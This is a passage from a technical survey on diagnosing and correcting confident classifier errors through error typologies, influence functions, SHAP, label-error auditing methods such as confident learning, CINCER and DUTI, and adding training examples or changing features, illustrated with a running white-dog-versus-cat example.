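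| Representation error | No classifier of the chosen kind can get every training example right with the available features | Such a procedure still fails when all the labels are correct | Add a feature or use a more flexible kind of classifier |
| Boundary error | The training data lacked the example | Add the example with its true label, retrain, and see whether all the training examples come out right | Keep the example and collect more like it |

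"Missing-example error" is a clearer name for what Meek calls a "boundary error", because the category does not depend on the classifier's confidence score. A white dog labelled "cat" with a confidence of 0.953 can be a boundary error.

Learner errors arise in two ways. Training may fail to find the classifier with the lowest loss (a measure of how badly a classifier fits its training data), or the classifier with the lowest loss may still make mistakes. The second problem often happens because developers penalise large weights, which tends to improve results on new data. Meek proved that logistic regression without such a penalty makes no learner errors. Developers who want to keep the penalty can weaken it temporarily to see whether the error disappears.

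No program can reliably distinguish mislabelling errors from representation errors. If two pictures have identical features but different labels, either a label is wrong or the classifier needs another feature, and someone has to look at the pictures to decide. Meek suggests showing that person an "invalidation set", the smallest set of training examples that the classifier can't get entirely right. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, this set has at most two more examples than there are features, no matter how large the training data is.

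### Testing one white dog

The classifier in the first row of the earlier white-dog table uses only colour and labels a white dog "cat" with confidence 0.953. A developer would first confirm that the picture shows a dog, then add it to the training data with the label "dog" and retrain. Weights of 0 on colour and 3 on nose shape classify every picture correctly, so logistic regression without a penalty will find weights that do so. Because adding the picture and retraining corrects the mistake, it is a missing-example error.

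With a penalty, one picture may not be enough. The usual loss for an example is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 cats and black dogs, all classified correctly with p = 0.953, plus the one white dog. The total loss is 51.6 if the classifier uses only colour and 48.6 if it uses only nose shape, a difference of 3.0. If the penalty for using nose shape exceeds the penalty for using colour by more than 3.0, the procedure will still use colour. This can happen when nose shape is recorded on a smaller scale and so needs a larger weight. The white dog is then a learner error, and the developer can weaken the penalty or add more white dogs. With twenty white dogs, the difference in loss would be 60.

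If a classifier that separates dogs from cats uses colour as its only feature, retraining can't make it label both a white dog and a white cat correctly. These two examples form an invalidation set. A person who sees that both labels are right will conclude that this is a representation error and that the classifier needs another feature, such as nose shape.

The retraining test is less informative for classifiers that can memorise their training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example. After the developer adds the picture of the white dog to the training data, the classifier will get that picture right, but it may still label the next white dog "cat". Large neural networks can memorise examples too. A better test would be to add half of the known white dog pictures to the training data and check the classifier on the other half.

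Meek also assumes that every input has one true label that a teacher could supply. In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical test results, the five without the disease would count as representation errors, although there may be no feature anyone could record that distinguishes them from the other 95.

### Where does a change in the data fit?

Many confident errors occur because the inputs in use differ from the training data, a difference researchers call distribution shift or domain mismatch. Meek's four types classify errors by what would correct them. Shift is a cause of errors rather than a fifth type, and the same kind of shift can lead to errors of several types.

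If a shelter that used to take in only black dogs starts taking in white ones, its classifier may make missing-example errors. If a firm broadens its definition of hate speech, some of its old training labels become wrong, and the classifier will keep repeating them. The hospital in the earlier example, which sees an unfamiliar infection but doesn't record travel, has a representation error. Collecting more data would help the shelter, but the firm has to relabel its old data and the hospital has to start recording travel.

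### Which training examples were responsible?

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s to estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were missing. Developers could find out by deleting the example and retraining, but doing this for every example would take far too long. An influence function estimates the result from the trained classifier:

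influence of z on t = −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here t is the misclassified input and z is a training example. The gradient g(z) lists how fast the loss on z would rise as each weight increases, and g(t) does the same for t. The Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. The formula starts with the effect of z on the weights, reduces it where the rest of the training data constrain them, and calculates how much the remaining change in the weights alters the loss on t.

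A positive influence means giving z more weight would make the error worse. Removing z from n training examples changes the loss on t by about −influence/n. If a training picture has an influence of 50 on the white dog and there are 1,000 pictures, removing it lowers the loss by 0.05, which raises the probability of "dog" only from 0.047 to 0.050. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its answer.

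In logistic regression, an example's influence is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to the label other than the recorded one. If the classifier predicts the recorded label with probability 0.953, this value is 0.047. If it predicts the other label with probability 0.953, the value is 0.953, about 20 times as large. Mislabelled and unusual examples therefore tend to have more influence. Koh and Liang also used influence to choose which labels people should check.

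Koh and Liang's clearest test of tracing used records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals. A logistic regression with 127 features predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of them had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had returned. The classifier then made errors on many children in the test data.

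Measuring how much each training patient influenced an error revealed the problem. For a randomly chosen child whom the classifier got wrong, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned to hospital made the error worse, and the fourth made it less severe. A further calculation pointed to the feature that marks a patient as a child. Looking at the weights had not revealed the problem, because 14 other features had larger weights than this one.

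This is a strong result, although the planted fault was confined to a small and distinctive group. However, the records of the four children were correct, and the error arose because the researchers had removed 20 other children. Influence can rank only the examples that are present, so a developer has to infer what is missing. The ranking would not help with this in the white-dog example, because all the training pictures push the weights in the same direction by the same amount and therefore have the same influence on the white dog.

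A simpler method is to show the training examples most similar to the misclassified input. This is quick and can hint at the cause. If a white dog was classified as a cat, for example, its nearest neighbours might all be white cats. But similarity doesn't show how those examples affected training. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and found that some of the training images most harmful to recognising a particular 7 were also 7s. Some of the training images that most helped a dog-and-fish classifier recognise a fish were of dogs.

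### How reliable are influence estimates?

Koh and Liang checked their influence estimates by removing training examples and retraining. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network whose training had not fully settled, the correlation was 0.86 among the 100 most influential examples. They also used influence to design imperceptible changes to the training images of a classifier that told dogs from fish. For 335 of the 591 test images it had got right, changing one of the 1,800 training images and retraining was enough to flip its answer. These results show that influence can identify real causes, but the dog and fish experiment retrained only the classifier's final layer, which is a much easier case than a whole network.

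Two methods can point to different training examples even when neither makes a calculation error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed exact influence for a logistic regression on pictures of clothing. The ranking of training examples changed when they measured the effect on a class's raw score instead of on the loss, and when they removed examples instead of giving them more weight. The ranking based on one further training step was almost uncorrelated with the one based on the standard influence formula.

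A developer should therefore decide what to ask before choosing a method. For a white dog mistaken for a cat, it may be useful to ask which examples raise the score for "cat" relative to "dog". Li and colleagues report that measures matched to the behaviour of interest can find relevant examples that the usual loss-based measures miss. They also show that a similarity score equals the effect of one small training step that ignores the example's label, so such a score can't show that the label was wrong.

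Training adds further uncertainty. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. They found examples that greatly changed the spread of results over many training runs without necessarily changing the average. An example may therefore contribute to an error in one trained version of a classifier but not in another.

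*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines methods that follow a model through its training. Their estimates can be wrong if the formula assumes a different weight-update rule or data order from the one the developers used. *Integrated Influence* (2025) compares its method with influence functions and TracIn, which follows training, and finds that the older two fell further behind as the training data became noisier, a discouraging result for tracing errors to bad labels.

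The top of a ranking of influential examples may be more trustworthy than the rest. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK, a popular method for large networks, can produce a ranking that differs considerably from the true one but still reliably identifies the most influential examples. However, *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) describes how adding noise or removing a few examples can significantly alter the rankings in deep networks. A developer could retrain the classifier several times and investigate only the examples that rank near the top each time.

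Even a correct ranking needs interpretation. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traced a sheep misclassified as a dog to two training images, one of a dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep together. A map of the second image highlighted the dog. The explanation is convincing because the dalmatian looks like the sheep, but only retraining without the two images would show whether they were enough to cause the error.

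### Which features produced the answer?

Feature attributions divide a prediction among the features of the input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which does this with Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The calculation starts from the classifier's average output and reveals the features one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change in the expected output. This change can depend on which features have already been revealed, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders.

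Suppose again that the classifier uses only colour, with a weight of 3, and that half of the training pictures show cats. The average z is 0 and the white dog's z is 3, so SHAP divides the difference of 3 between colour and nose shape. Every animal with a dog-like nose in the training data is black, so learning the nose shape first lowers the expected z from 0 to −3. Learning that the animal is white then raises it to 3.

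| Order in which features are revealed | Credit for colour | Credit for nose shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, then nose shape | 3 | 0 |
| Nose shape, then colour | 6 | −3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.5 | −1.5 |

Nose shape receives −1.5 although the classifier ignores it, because it was correlated with colour in the training data. Exact SHAP values are hard to compute when there are many features, so programs often assume that the features are independent. For a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value is then its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Colour gets 3 × (1 − 0) = 3, and nose shape gets 0 because its weight is 0. These values describe the classifier's calculation better, but assuming independence means considering animals, such as white dogs, that the training data didn't contain.

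Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions for dividing a prediction in this way, including that the parts add up to the prediction. Their proof doesn't establish which expected values to use, and the example shows that this choice can affect whether a feature the model doesn't use appears to matter.

An attribution also doesn't show that the classifier was wrong to use a feature. If the features are independent, a real white cat would get the same values as the white dog, 3 for colour and 0 for nose shape. The attribution doesn't show why training favoured colour either, so people can't use it to decide whether to add pictures or change the features.

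### Asking people what the classifier should have learned

Liu, Guo and Mahmud (2021), in *When and Why does a Model Fail?*, asked people to judge the features a classifier had learned instead of its individual predictions. The classifier labelled short texts as positive, negative or neutral. They measured how much each word affected the classifier's answers and showed crowd workers the 2,000 most influential positive and negative words, each with a dictionary definition. Five workers judged each word. The workers reached a clear verdict on 1,725 words and decided that the classifier had learned 161 of them wrongly. For example, it treated "netflix" as negative and the restaurant chain "panera" as positive.

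The program then calculated the share of each prediction that came from suspect words. The classifier called "Panera gives me diarrhea" positive, with "panera" contributing 0.576 to that answer and "gives" contributing 0.046. Of these, only "panera" was suspect, so the share was 0.576/0.622, or 0.93. In "Panera is good" the share was 0.50, because "good" also supported the answer.

On a standard set of tweets, 67.7% of the predictions the program flagged at its loosest setting were wrong, as were 85.9% of those it flagged at its strictest. The classifier was right only 46.3% of the time, so flagging predictions at random would have found errors about 54% of the time, and the loosest setting was only a modest improvement on that. But about 40% of the errors caught at the strictest setting had confidence scores above 0.7, so a check of uncertain predictions would probably have missed them.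 Liu and colleagues left repairs to future work and didn't test whether correcting a word's effect would remove the errors they attributed to it.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues asked people to compare what a classifier of room photographs had learned with what it should know. In their example, a classifier labels a kitchen as a conference room partly because it relies on a chair and the ceiling, and partly because it does not use the oven, microwave, counter and sink.

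The researchers recruited 300 crowd workers for each of two tasks, which covered 300 pictures from each of two collections. In the first task, workers checked a computer-generated list of the objects in a picture, rated how relevant each was to recognising the room, added missing objects and marked the indispensable ones. In the second, different workers saw a map of the pixels that had most affected the classifier's answer. They drew boxes around the highlighted objects, named them and rated their relevance. Comparing the answers from the two tasks produces a short diagnosis, such as "kitchen labelled as conference room, oven missed". The program then looks for confident predictions on similar pictures, which may share the same fault.

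To know the right diagnoses in advance, the researchers created nine faults by removing specific objects from the training pictures. The method identified all nine faults in one collection and eight in the other, but how well it found the affected pictures varied widely. On one classifier and collection, it found all 98 errors caused by a missed sofa in living rooms, with no false alarms. For kindergartens where the classifier had missed "boy wearing shirt", it found only about 15% of the errors, and fewer than one in ten of the pictures it flagged had that error.

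The method had a better balance of precision (the share of flagged pictures that were errors) and recall (the share of errors that it found) than the bandit search of Lakkaraju and colleagues in every setting. In one of the paper's comparisons, however, the bandit search found 63% of the errors and the new method 53%, which contradicts the paper's claim that the new method was best on every separate measure. Asking workers what the classifier should know, as well as what it had learned, added 5% to both precision and recall. That is a small gain for a task that needs a second set of workers, although the task was more useful when the budget was small.

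Other tools help people look for a pattern themselves. AnchorViz, which Chen, Suh and colleagues presented in 2018, lets users lay out data by concept. A user who chose "dog" as a concept might notice a group of animals close to the other dogs but labelled "cat". In *An Active Learning Pipeline for NLU Error Detection in Conversational Agents*, Pascual, Bercher and colleagues (2023) took virtual-assistant requests that three models classified differently, grouped them, and gave each group three topic words. One group consisted of questions, such as when the user's next dentist appointment was, that the assistant had mistaken for instructions to delete an event. The groups make the pattern obvious but don't show its cause. The researchers also simulated the experts who would label the requests.

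### Do people find the true cause or a plausible story?

The best evidence comes from a study of *ESCAPE*, a program that lets users name a suspected cause and measure it. For example, a user who suspects that grass misleads a classifier collects patches of grass from several pictures. The program then calculates how strongly grass is associated with each class in the training data and how much it affects the wrong predictions. A good explanation needs both measurements, since grass could be common in pictures of dogs without affecting the classifier's answers.

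In the study, 22 people with experience in machine learning or statistics looked for five faults that the researchers had planted in a classifier of cats and dogs. Half used the full tool, while the others had a table of the classifier's errors and a list of pictures with each picture's true class, predicted class and confidence.

| Planted association | Found with the full tool | Found with the simpler one |
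|---|---|---|
| Cage with cats | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass with dogs | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Person with dogs | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink object with cats | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue with dogs | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

The tool clearly helped with cages and grass, but with so few people the difference for "person" could be due to chance. On average, users of the full tool found two of the five faults. The researchers report a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.39, so people were usually right when they named a cause but missed most causes. The two faults that almost nobody found were the weakest.

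Participants often reasoned from common sense, for example that cats live indoors and are likely to be near a cage or household objects. Such reasoning can produce the right answer without any evidence about the classifier, and in this study it agreed with some of the planted faults. Common sense can't explain the whole result, because participants with the simpler tool had it too and mostly failed. A fault that contradicts common sense would still be a harder test.

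Even a correct name for the cause of an error can be too narrow. One of two experts who tried the tool suspected that the classifier associated cages with cats, as the researchers had intended. When he looked at the pictures most strongly linked to "cage", he also found tiles, leashes, walls and rugs. The classifier had apparently learned to respond to stripes and grids in general. A developer who added only pictures of dogs in cages might not correct the errors on dogs with leashes.

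*ESCAPE* also tests a suspected cause directly. Removing the "grass" component from the classifier's internal representation of 200 training pictures raised its accuracy from 91.8% to 93.2%, while making the same change to 200 random pictures lowered it to 91.5%. This supports the claim that grass contributed to the errors, although overall accuracy doesn't show which errors disappeared. A developer could check by comparing accuracy on pictures of cats on grass and cats indoors, before and after the change. If grass was the cause, the improvement should be mostly in the pictures of cats on grass.

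## When does correcting labels or adding training data help?

Correcting labels helps when the recorded class is wrong, and adding data helps when the training set lacks a kind of example that the available features can distinguish. Checking the labels first is worthwhile because reviewers who re-examined the apparent errors of one very accurate image classifier found that almost half weren't clear errors. In the one experiment described below that compared ways of retraining to fix real errors, using new examples written to match a suspected cause worked better than using the errors themselves.

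### When the classifier is right and the label is wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a classifier's predictions. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged example, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. Each worker chose the recorded label, the classifier's alternative, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

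Averaged over the ten collections, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this rule, which implies that at least 3.3% of all the labels were wrong. The results varied a great deal:

| Collection | Flagged labels checked | Recorded label upheld | Classifier's label preferred | Both labels fit | Neither fits, or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,524 | 1,428 | 597 | 891 |
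| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 1,650 | 318 | 20 | 247 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 630 | 1,047 | 20 | 803 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 585 | 173 | – | 552 |

The classifier can be wrong even when the label is wrong too. On ImageNet, the workers accepted the classifier's answer, alone or alongside the recorded one, for 37% of the flagged pictures. For most of the rejected film-review labels, the workers reached no majority, so those labels are better described as disputed than as wrong.

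Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined 676 apparent mistakes that their classifier, ViT-3B, made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. Earlier reviewers had already listed every acceptable label they could find for these pictures. A panel of five reviewed all 676 mistakes and overturned 298 (44%), because the classifier's answer was right or debatable or the recorded label was faulty. The title refers to a picture labelled "dough" that the classifier called "bagel". It also called a yellow car a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same model of car with the same design of number plate.

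The panel overturned a similar share of other apparent errors, including 47 of 100 that the same network made on a newer set of photographs and 92 of 198 new ones made by a second network. About 40% of ViT-3B's 378 remaining mistakes were "major", meaning a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong.

The share of apparent errors that are really label errors rises as the classifier improves. Suppose there are two classes, 2% of the labels are wrong, and the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the label is wrong in about 16% of the cases where the two disagree. If the classifier is wrong only 1% of the time, that figure is about 67%.

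Reviewing only a classifier's apparent mistakes can raise but not lower its measured accuracy, because the panel never sees pictures that the classifier and the label get wrong in the same way. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the panellists weren't experts on dog breeds or other animals. The panellists could see the network's answer and score while judging, which may have swayed them.

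Label errors can also affect which classifier an organisation chooses. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on the ImageNet pictures whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. They suggest that large networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. However, their choice of pictures favoured networks similar to ResNet-50, including ResNet-18, because they kept only pictures where ResNet-50 disagreed with the original label and the workers agreed with ResNet-50. On the whole ImageNet set, removing the label errors left the rankings largely unchanged.

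### How does confident learning find suspect labels?

The program in that audit used a method from *Confident Learning* (2019), which estimates how often people have mislabelled each class as each of the others. The method starts with predictions from cross-validation, because a classifier trained on an example could have memorised its wrong label.

Suppose people have labelled 600 pictures "cat" and 400 "dog". The program first calculates a threshold for each class by averaging the probability that the classifier gives to that class over the pictures labelled with it. Say the thresholds are 0.85 for "cat" and 0.75 for "dog". A picture then counts as a confident cat if the classifier gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.85, and as a confident dog if it gives "dog" at least 0.75. Each class has its own threshold because the classifier may be generally less sure about one class than the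 other.

The program then counts the confident pictures under each recorded label:

| Recorded label | Confident cat | Confident dog | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 432 | 18 | 150 | 600 |
| Dog | 30 | 270 | 100 | 400 |

Of the 450 confident pictures labelled "cat", 18 (4%) look like dogs, so the program estimates that 24 of all 600 "cat" labels are wrong. Of the 300 confident pictures labelled "dog", 30 (10%) look like cats, so it estimates that 40 of all 400 "dog" labels are wrong, for a total of 64. Northcutt and colleagues then rank the examples by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label, and flag the lowest-ranked ones, here 64.

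Confident learning treats a classifier's confident disagreement with a label as a sign that the label is wrong, but a blind spot in the classifier can cause the same disagreement. If a classifier has learned that only cats are white, confident learning will flag correctly labelled white dogs. The 2,524 ImageNet labels that the workers upheld are therefore a useful list of possible high-confidence errors. Examples from the audit include a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane's cockpit. A developer who deletes every flagged example without checking it may remove pictures that could have corrected the classifier.

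Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. If labellers have called nearly every white dog a cat, the classifier will learn to do the same, and the program will flag none of those labels.

To measure how many wrong labels the method misses, experts examined one flagged and one unflagged picture from almost every ImageNet class. They found wrong labels on 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the unflagged ones, so checking flagged labels first is efficient. But there were about eight times as many unflagged pictures. At these rates, the flagged pictures contained only about a quarter of all the wrong labels, and 40% of the wrong labels that had one clear correction. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, the errors that confident learning found did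 not match those that people recognised.

### Showing the annotator the conflicting example

*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) presents CINCER, a program that shows the annotator each suspicious example beside a training example that conflicts with it. The annotator can then see why the label looks suspicious, which a list of suspect labels doesn't show, and can correct either label or both.

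CINCER works on examples that arrive one at a time. For each, it subtracts the classifier's probability for the recorded label from its probability for the predicted class. If a new white dog arrives with the label "dog" and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.953 and "dog" 0.047, the difference is 0.906. In the experiments, CINCER treated an example as suspicious if the difference was 0.2 or more.

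The program then searches the training examples labelled "cat" for the one that most lowers the predicted probability of "dog". It estimates each example's effect with influence functions. Teso and colleagues found the usual estimates unreliable on noisy data, so they replaced the Hessian with a more stable approximation, calculated only for the network's last layer.

For the white dog, the program might show a training picture of another white dog mislabelled "cat". Correcting that label removes one reason the classifier flagged the white dog. If the program shows a real white cat instead, both labels are right and relabelling can't resolve the conflict. This suggests that the classifier needs more data or another feature.

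Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five datasets after corrupting 20% of the training labels at random. It corrected 33% to 80% more labels than versions that checked only new examples or deleted the conflicting ones, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate. It detected about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other methods, and only about 5% of its questions were about pairs whose labels were both right. Pairing the questioned example with the most influential training example was more useful than pairing it with the closest one.

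Random corruption is an easy test, though, because a wrong label usually conflicts with the correct labels around it. Teso and colleagues leave systematic mistakes to future work and suggest that correcting them may require showing whole groups of conflicting examples.

### Working back from a few trusted answers

Systematic labeling mistakes are hard to find from the training data alone because the labels agree with one another. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) uses a few additional examples that experts have carefully verified, too few to train a classifier on. A program called DUTI then looks for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make a retrained classifier get the trusted examples right.

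One illustration of DUTI uses hiring records set in the world of the Harry Potter novels. The records list each graduate's magical ancestry and education, and the Ministry of Magic has been rejecting well-educated graduates from non-magical families. A classifier trained on these records learns the same prejudice. Two trusted examples show how a fair employer, who considers only education, would have decided. DUTI uses them to flag the past decisions that were probably unfair.

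Trying every combination of label changes would take too long, so DUTI lets each label shift partly from one class to another and minimises:

total = average loss on the trusted examples + average loss on the training data with its new labels + γ × share of label weight moved

A large γ penalizes changes heavily, so at first the program flags only a few labels. It then halves γ repeatedly, flagging more each time, until it has flagged as many as the expert is willing to check. The labels it flags first are the most suspect, and it also suggests a new class for each.

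Zhang and colleagues report that DUTI finds wrong labels effectively, but they simulated the mistakes because they knew of no public dataset with documented ones. The published version also requires a classifier whose training has a single best solution, which rules out most neural networks.

DUTI treats errors as the result of wrong labels, so its suggestions can be wrong when the labels are correct. Suppose a classifier uses only colour and an expert supplies one trusted white dog. DUTI can make the classifier call white animals dogs only by suggesting that more than half of the non-black cats be relabelled as dogs. An expert who checks these suggestions will reject them because the animals are cats. A long list of rejected suggestions is evidence that the classifier needs another feature.

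### What if reviewers disagree or share a bias?

All these methods rely on people to decide which label is right. In the expert review of ImageNet labels, at least two experts judged each picture, and they agreed on 77% of the pictures before discussing the rest. They averaged 67 seconds per label, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers. The two groups rejected almost the same share of flagged labels, but the workers accepted the classifier's suggestion for 25% of the pictures and the experts for 18%. The experts more often said neither label fitted, perhaps because they knew of a better one.

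Discussion can be more useful than a vote when one person has noticed something the others missed. Vasudevan and colleagues report that a single panellist's evidence changed the outcome in a fair number of cases. Their panel voted only after the minority had argued its case, and recorded ties as "unclear". When people still disagree after discussion, forcing a single label creates an apparent error whichever class the classifier chooses.

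A bias that all the reviewers share is more dangerous because it doesn't cause disagreement. If five reviewers each misjudge 10% of pictures independently, the majority will be wrong on only 0.9% of them. If all five believe that a certain white breed of dog is a cat, they will vote unanimously for the wrong label on every picture of that breed. Adding reviewers with the same training won't help. DUTI won't either if the same people choose the trusted examples, because their answers will agree with the biased labels. The correction has to come from another kind of evidence, such as a pedigree record for a dog or a laboratory result for a patient.

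### Does human review still add accuracy?

Letting a model correct labels without human review saves effort but can introduce more errors than it fixes. In the ImageNet audit, accepting all 5,440 of the program's suggestions would have corrected 1,428 labels but replaced 2,524 right ones with wrong ones. The same policy would have done more harm than good in six of the nine collections for which Northcutt and colleagues give these counts. It would have helped with the sketches and newsgroup posts, and slightly with Amazon reviews.

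These classifiers are now old, but a more accurate one doesn't necessarily remove the need for review. ViT-3B gave an acceptable answer for about 98% of the pictures. When its answer conflicted with the listed labels, though, the panel sided with the listed labels about 56% of the time. A reviewer of those disputed pictures would have to be right more often than that to improve on keeping every listed label.

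Whether one person can do so depends on the subject. Vasudevan and colleagues compared the two networks with the best human labeller from an earlier study, on 1,000 pictures:

| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human labeller | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Second network (Greedy Soups) | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

A single reviewer who overrules these networks on a dog breed will probably make the labels worse unless she is an expert or has time to look the breed up. She is at least as accurate as the networks when labeling objects.

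Language models can now review text labels and give a confidence level for each. In the 2026 comparison of 19 language models described earlier, Claude Opus 5 had the best-calibrated confidence, so a team might use such a model and send people only the low-confidence labels. But then nobody would check the model's high-confidence mistakes, which is the original problem again, and those mistakes would become training data for the next classifier. The team would still need people to check a random sample of the high-confidence corrections.

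### When are examples missing?

Two of ViT-3B's obvious mistakes show that confident errors can look alike but have different causes. Vasudevan and colleagues searched the training data for the ten pictures most similar to each error. The network labeled a hammer as a shovel, and the ten closest pictures all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the test pictures was upright or outdoors, so such hammers are probably rare in the training data too, and adding some could help. The network also reported a dishwasher where there was none. Eight of the ten closest pictures showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view, which suggests that the labels need checking. Nobody retrained the network to test either explanation.

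New data is most efficient when errors cluster, but a very accurate classifier's errors may be spread out. Most pairs of classes that ViT-3B confused came up only once or twice, and the most common pairs came up five times each. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that cleaning or adding data for a few classes would not remove many of its mistakes.

In the experiment described earlier, Lippmann and colleagues had people and GPT-3.5 write new examples for suspected causes of error, to try to cover errors beyond those already found. The 168 people earned $12 an hour and their work cost $1,072 in total, compared with $46 for GPT-3.5. The new examples amounted to 2% of each training set. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the classifiers on up to the same number of known errors, correctly labeled.

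They tested BERT and Llama 2 on each of the three tasks with two programs that altered the test texts. An error counted as high-confidence if its score was at least 0.65. The table gives the average fall in these errors for each task, calculated from the published counts:

| Task | People's examples | GPT-3.5's examples | Known errors, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 43.7% | 27.7% | 6.2% |
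| Is a film review positive? | 18.7% | 23.8% | 8.1% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 2.6% | 18.8% | 9.6% |
| Average of the three tasks | 21.7% | 23.4% | 8.0% |
| All errors counted together | 15.4% | 22.4% | 9.8% |

The averages in the fourth row match the published paper's results section. The overall figures given earlier come from a previous version of the paper and are close to the last row. People look almost as good as GPT-3.5 when each task counts equally, because they did best on the task with the fewest errors.

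Several people didn't understand the question-and-answer task, and in one of its four tests their examples increased confident errors by 5.5%. On the sentence pairs, one person noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible verse, which GPT-3.5 had missed.

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 24 tests that used new examples, by about half a percentage point on average. Lippmann and colleagues describe it as unaffected because it changed by less than one point in every test. Part of the drop may be due to differences between runs, since the original classifiers' accuracy varied by a similar amount. The researchers measured accuracy on ordinary text but confident errors only on altered text, so the results don't show whether confident errors became rarer on the kind of text that users write.

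No one independently checked the labels on the new examples. Automatic filters removed texts that were very short or too unlike the training data, but whoever wrote an example also chose its label. The excerpt that the paper prints from GPT-3.5's review about the hypocritical hero contains no opinion of the film, so neither "positive" nor "negative" is clearly right.

Knowing the true cause seems to make this kind of repair much more effective. In a preliminary test, Lippmann and colleagues created blind spots by removing film reviews that contained certain positive or negative words. They wrote exact descriptions of the gaps and had ChatGPT write examples to fill them. Confident errors fell by 74% to 81%, compared with 31% for a classifier trained on a similar number of randomly chosen reviews. However, they also fell by 55% for a classifier trained on the complete data, so the examples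 did more than fill the gaps. The classifier was much simpler than BERT or Llama 2.

### Why can adding the worst errors make a classifier worse?

A developer might add many copies of the most confident errors to the training data so that they have more influence on training. This can help when the errors are real and the features can separate them from similar examples the classifier gets right. Otherwise, it can create more errors than it removes.

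Suppose the training data has 100 blurred pictures of white animals whose noses aren't visible, and 95 show cats and 5 show dogs. If nothing else distinguishes them, the best answer is "cat" at 0.95 for all of them, which is wrong five times. If the developer counts each of the five dogs 20 times, the training data will appear to contain 95 such cats and 100 such dogs. The classifier will then answer "dog" at 0.51 for every blurred white animal. This removes the five confident errors but misclassifies all 95 cats. Because the new errors have low scores, a developer who counts only high-confidence errors will think the correction fully worked.

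Repeating misclassified examples in training also increases the effect of bad labels. Almost half of ViT-3B's apparent errors were debatable or due to faulty labels. Repeating all the apparent errors of a good classifier like that would train it against many acceptable answers, so a person should check each label before adding the example.

Adding even single copies of real errors to the training data can lower accuracy. In the comparison by Lippmann and colleagues, retraining on relabelled errors lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, about as much as the newly written examples did, but removed far fewer confident errors. In the worst case, accuracy on the question-and-answer task fell from 89.9% to 88.2%. The Beat the Machine team had a similar experience when they tried to add the cases players found to their hate-speech classifier's training data.

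It is safer to add new examples from both of the confused classes, such as white cats along with white dogs, in roughly the proportions found in use. The classifier then has to find a feature that separates cats from dogs instead of learning that white animals are dogs. This can't work for the blurred animals, because none of the classifier's features tell them apart.

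## When do the features have to change?

A classifier needs different features when its inputs can't separate the cases it gets wrong from the ones it gets right, or when it relies on an input that won't predict the label after deployment. Adding correct labels from the same source solves neither problem, because they repeat what the training data already contain. Someone who knows the subject has to add a measurement, remove or re-encode an input, or mark the inputs that the classifier should ignore.

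### What labels can't settle

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a small dataset in which either of two rules explains every label. Its images are 5-by-5 grids of pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels match and the middle three pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. As with the classifiers in the white-dog table, more images of this kind couldn't show which rule is right. Ross and colleagues' network learned the corner rule every time they restarted its training.

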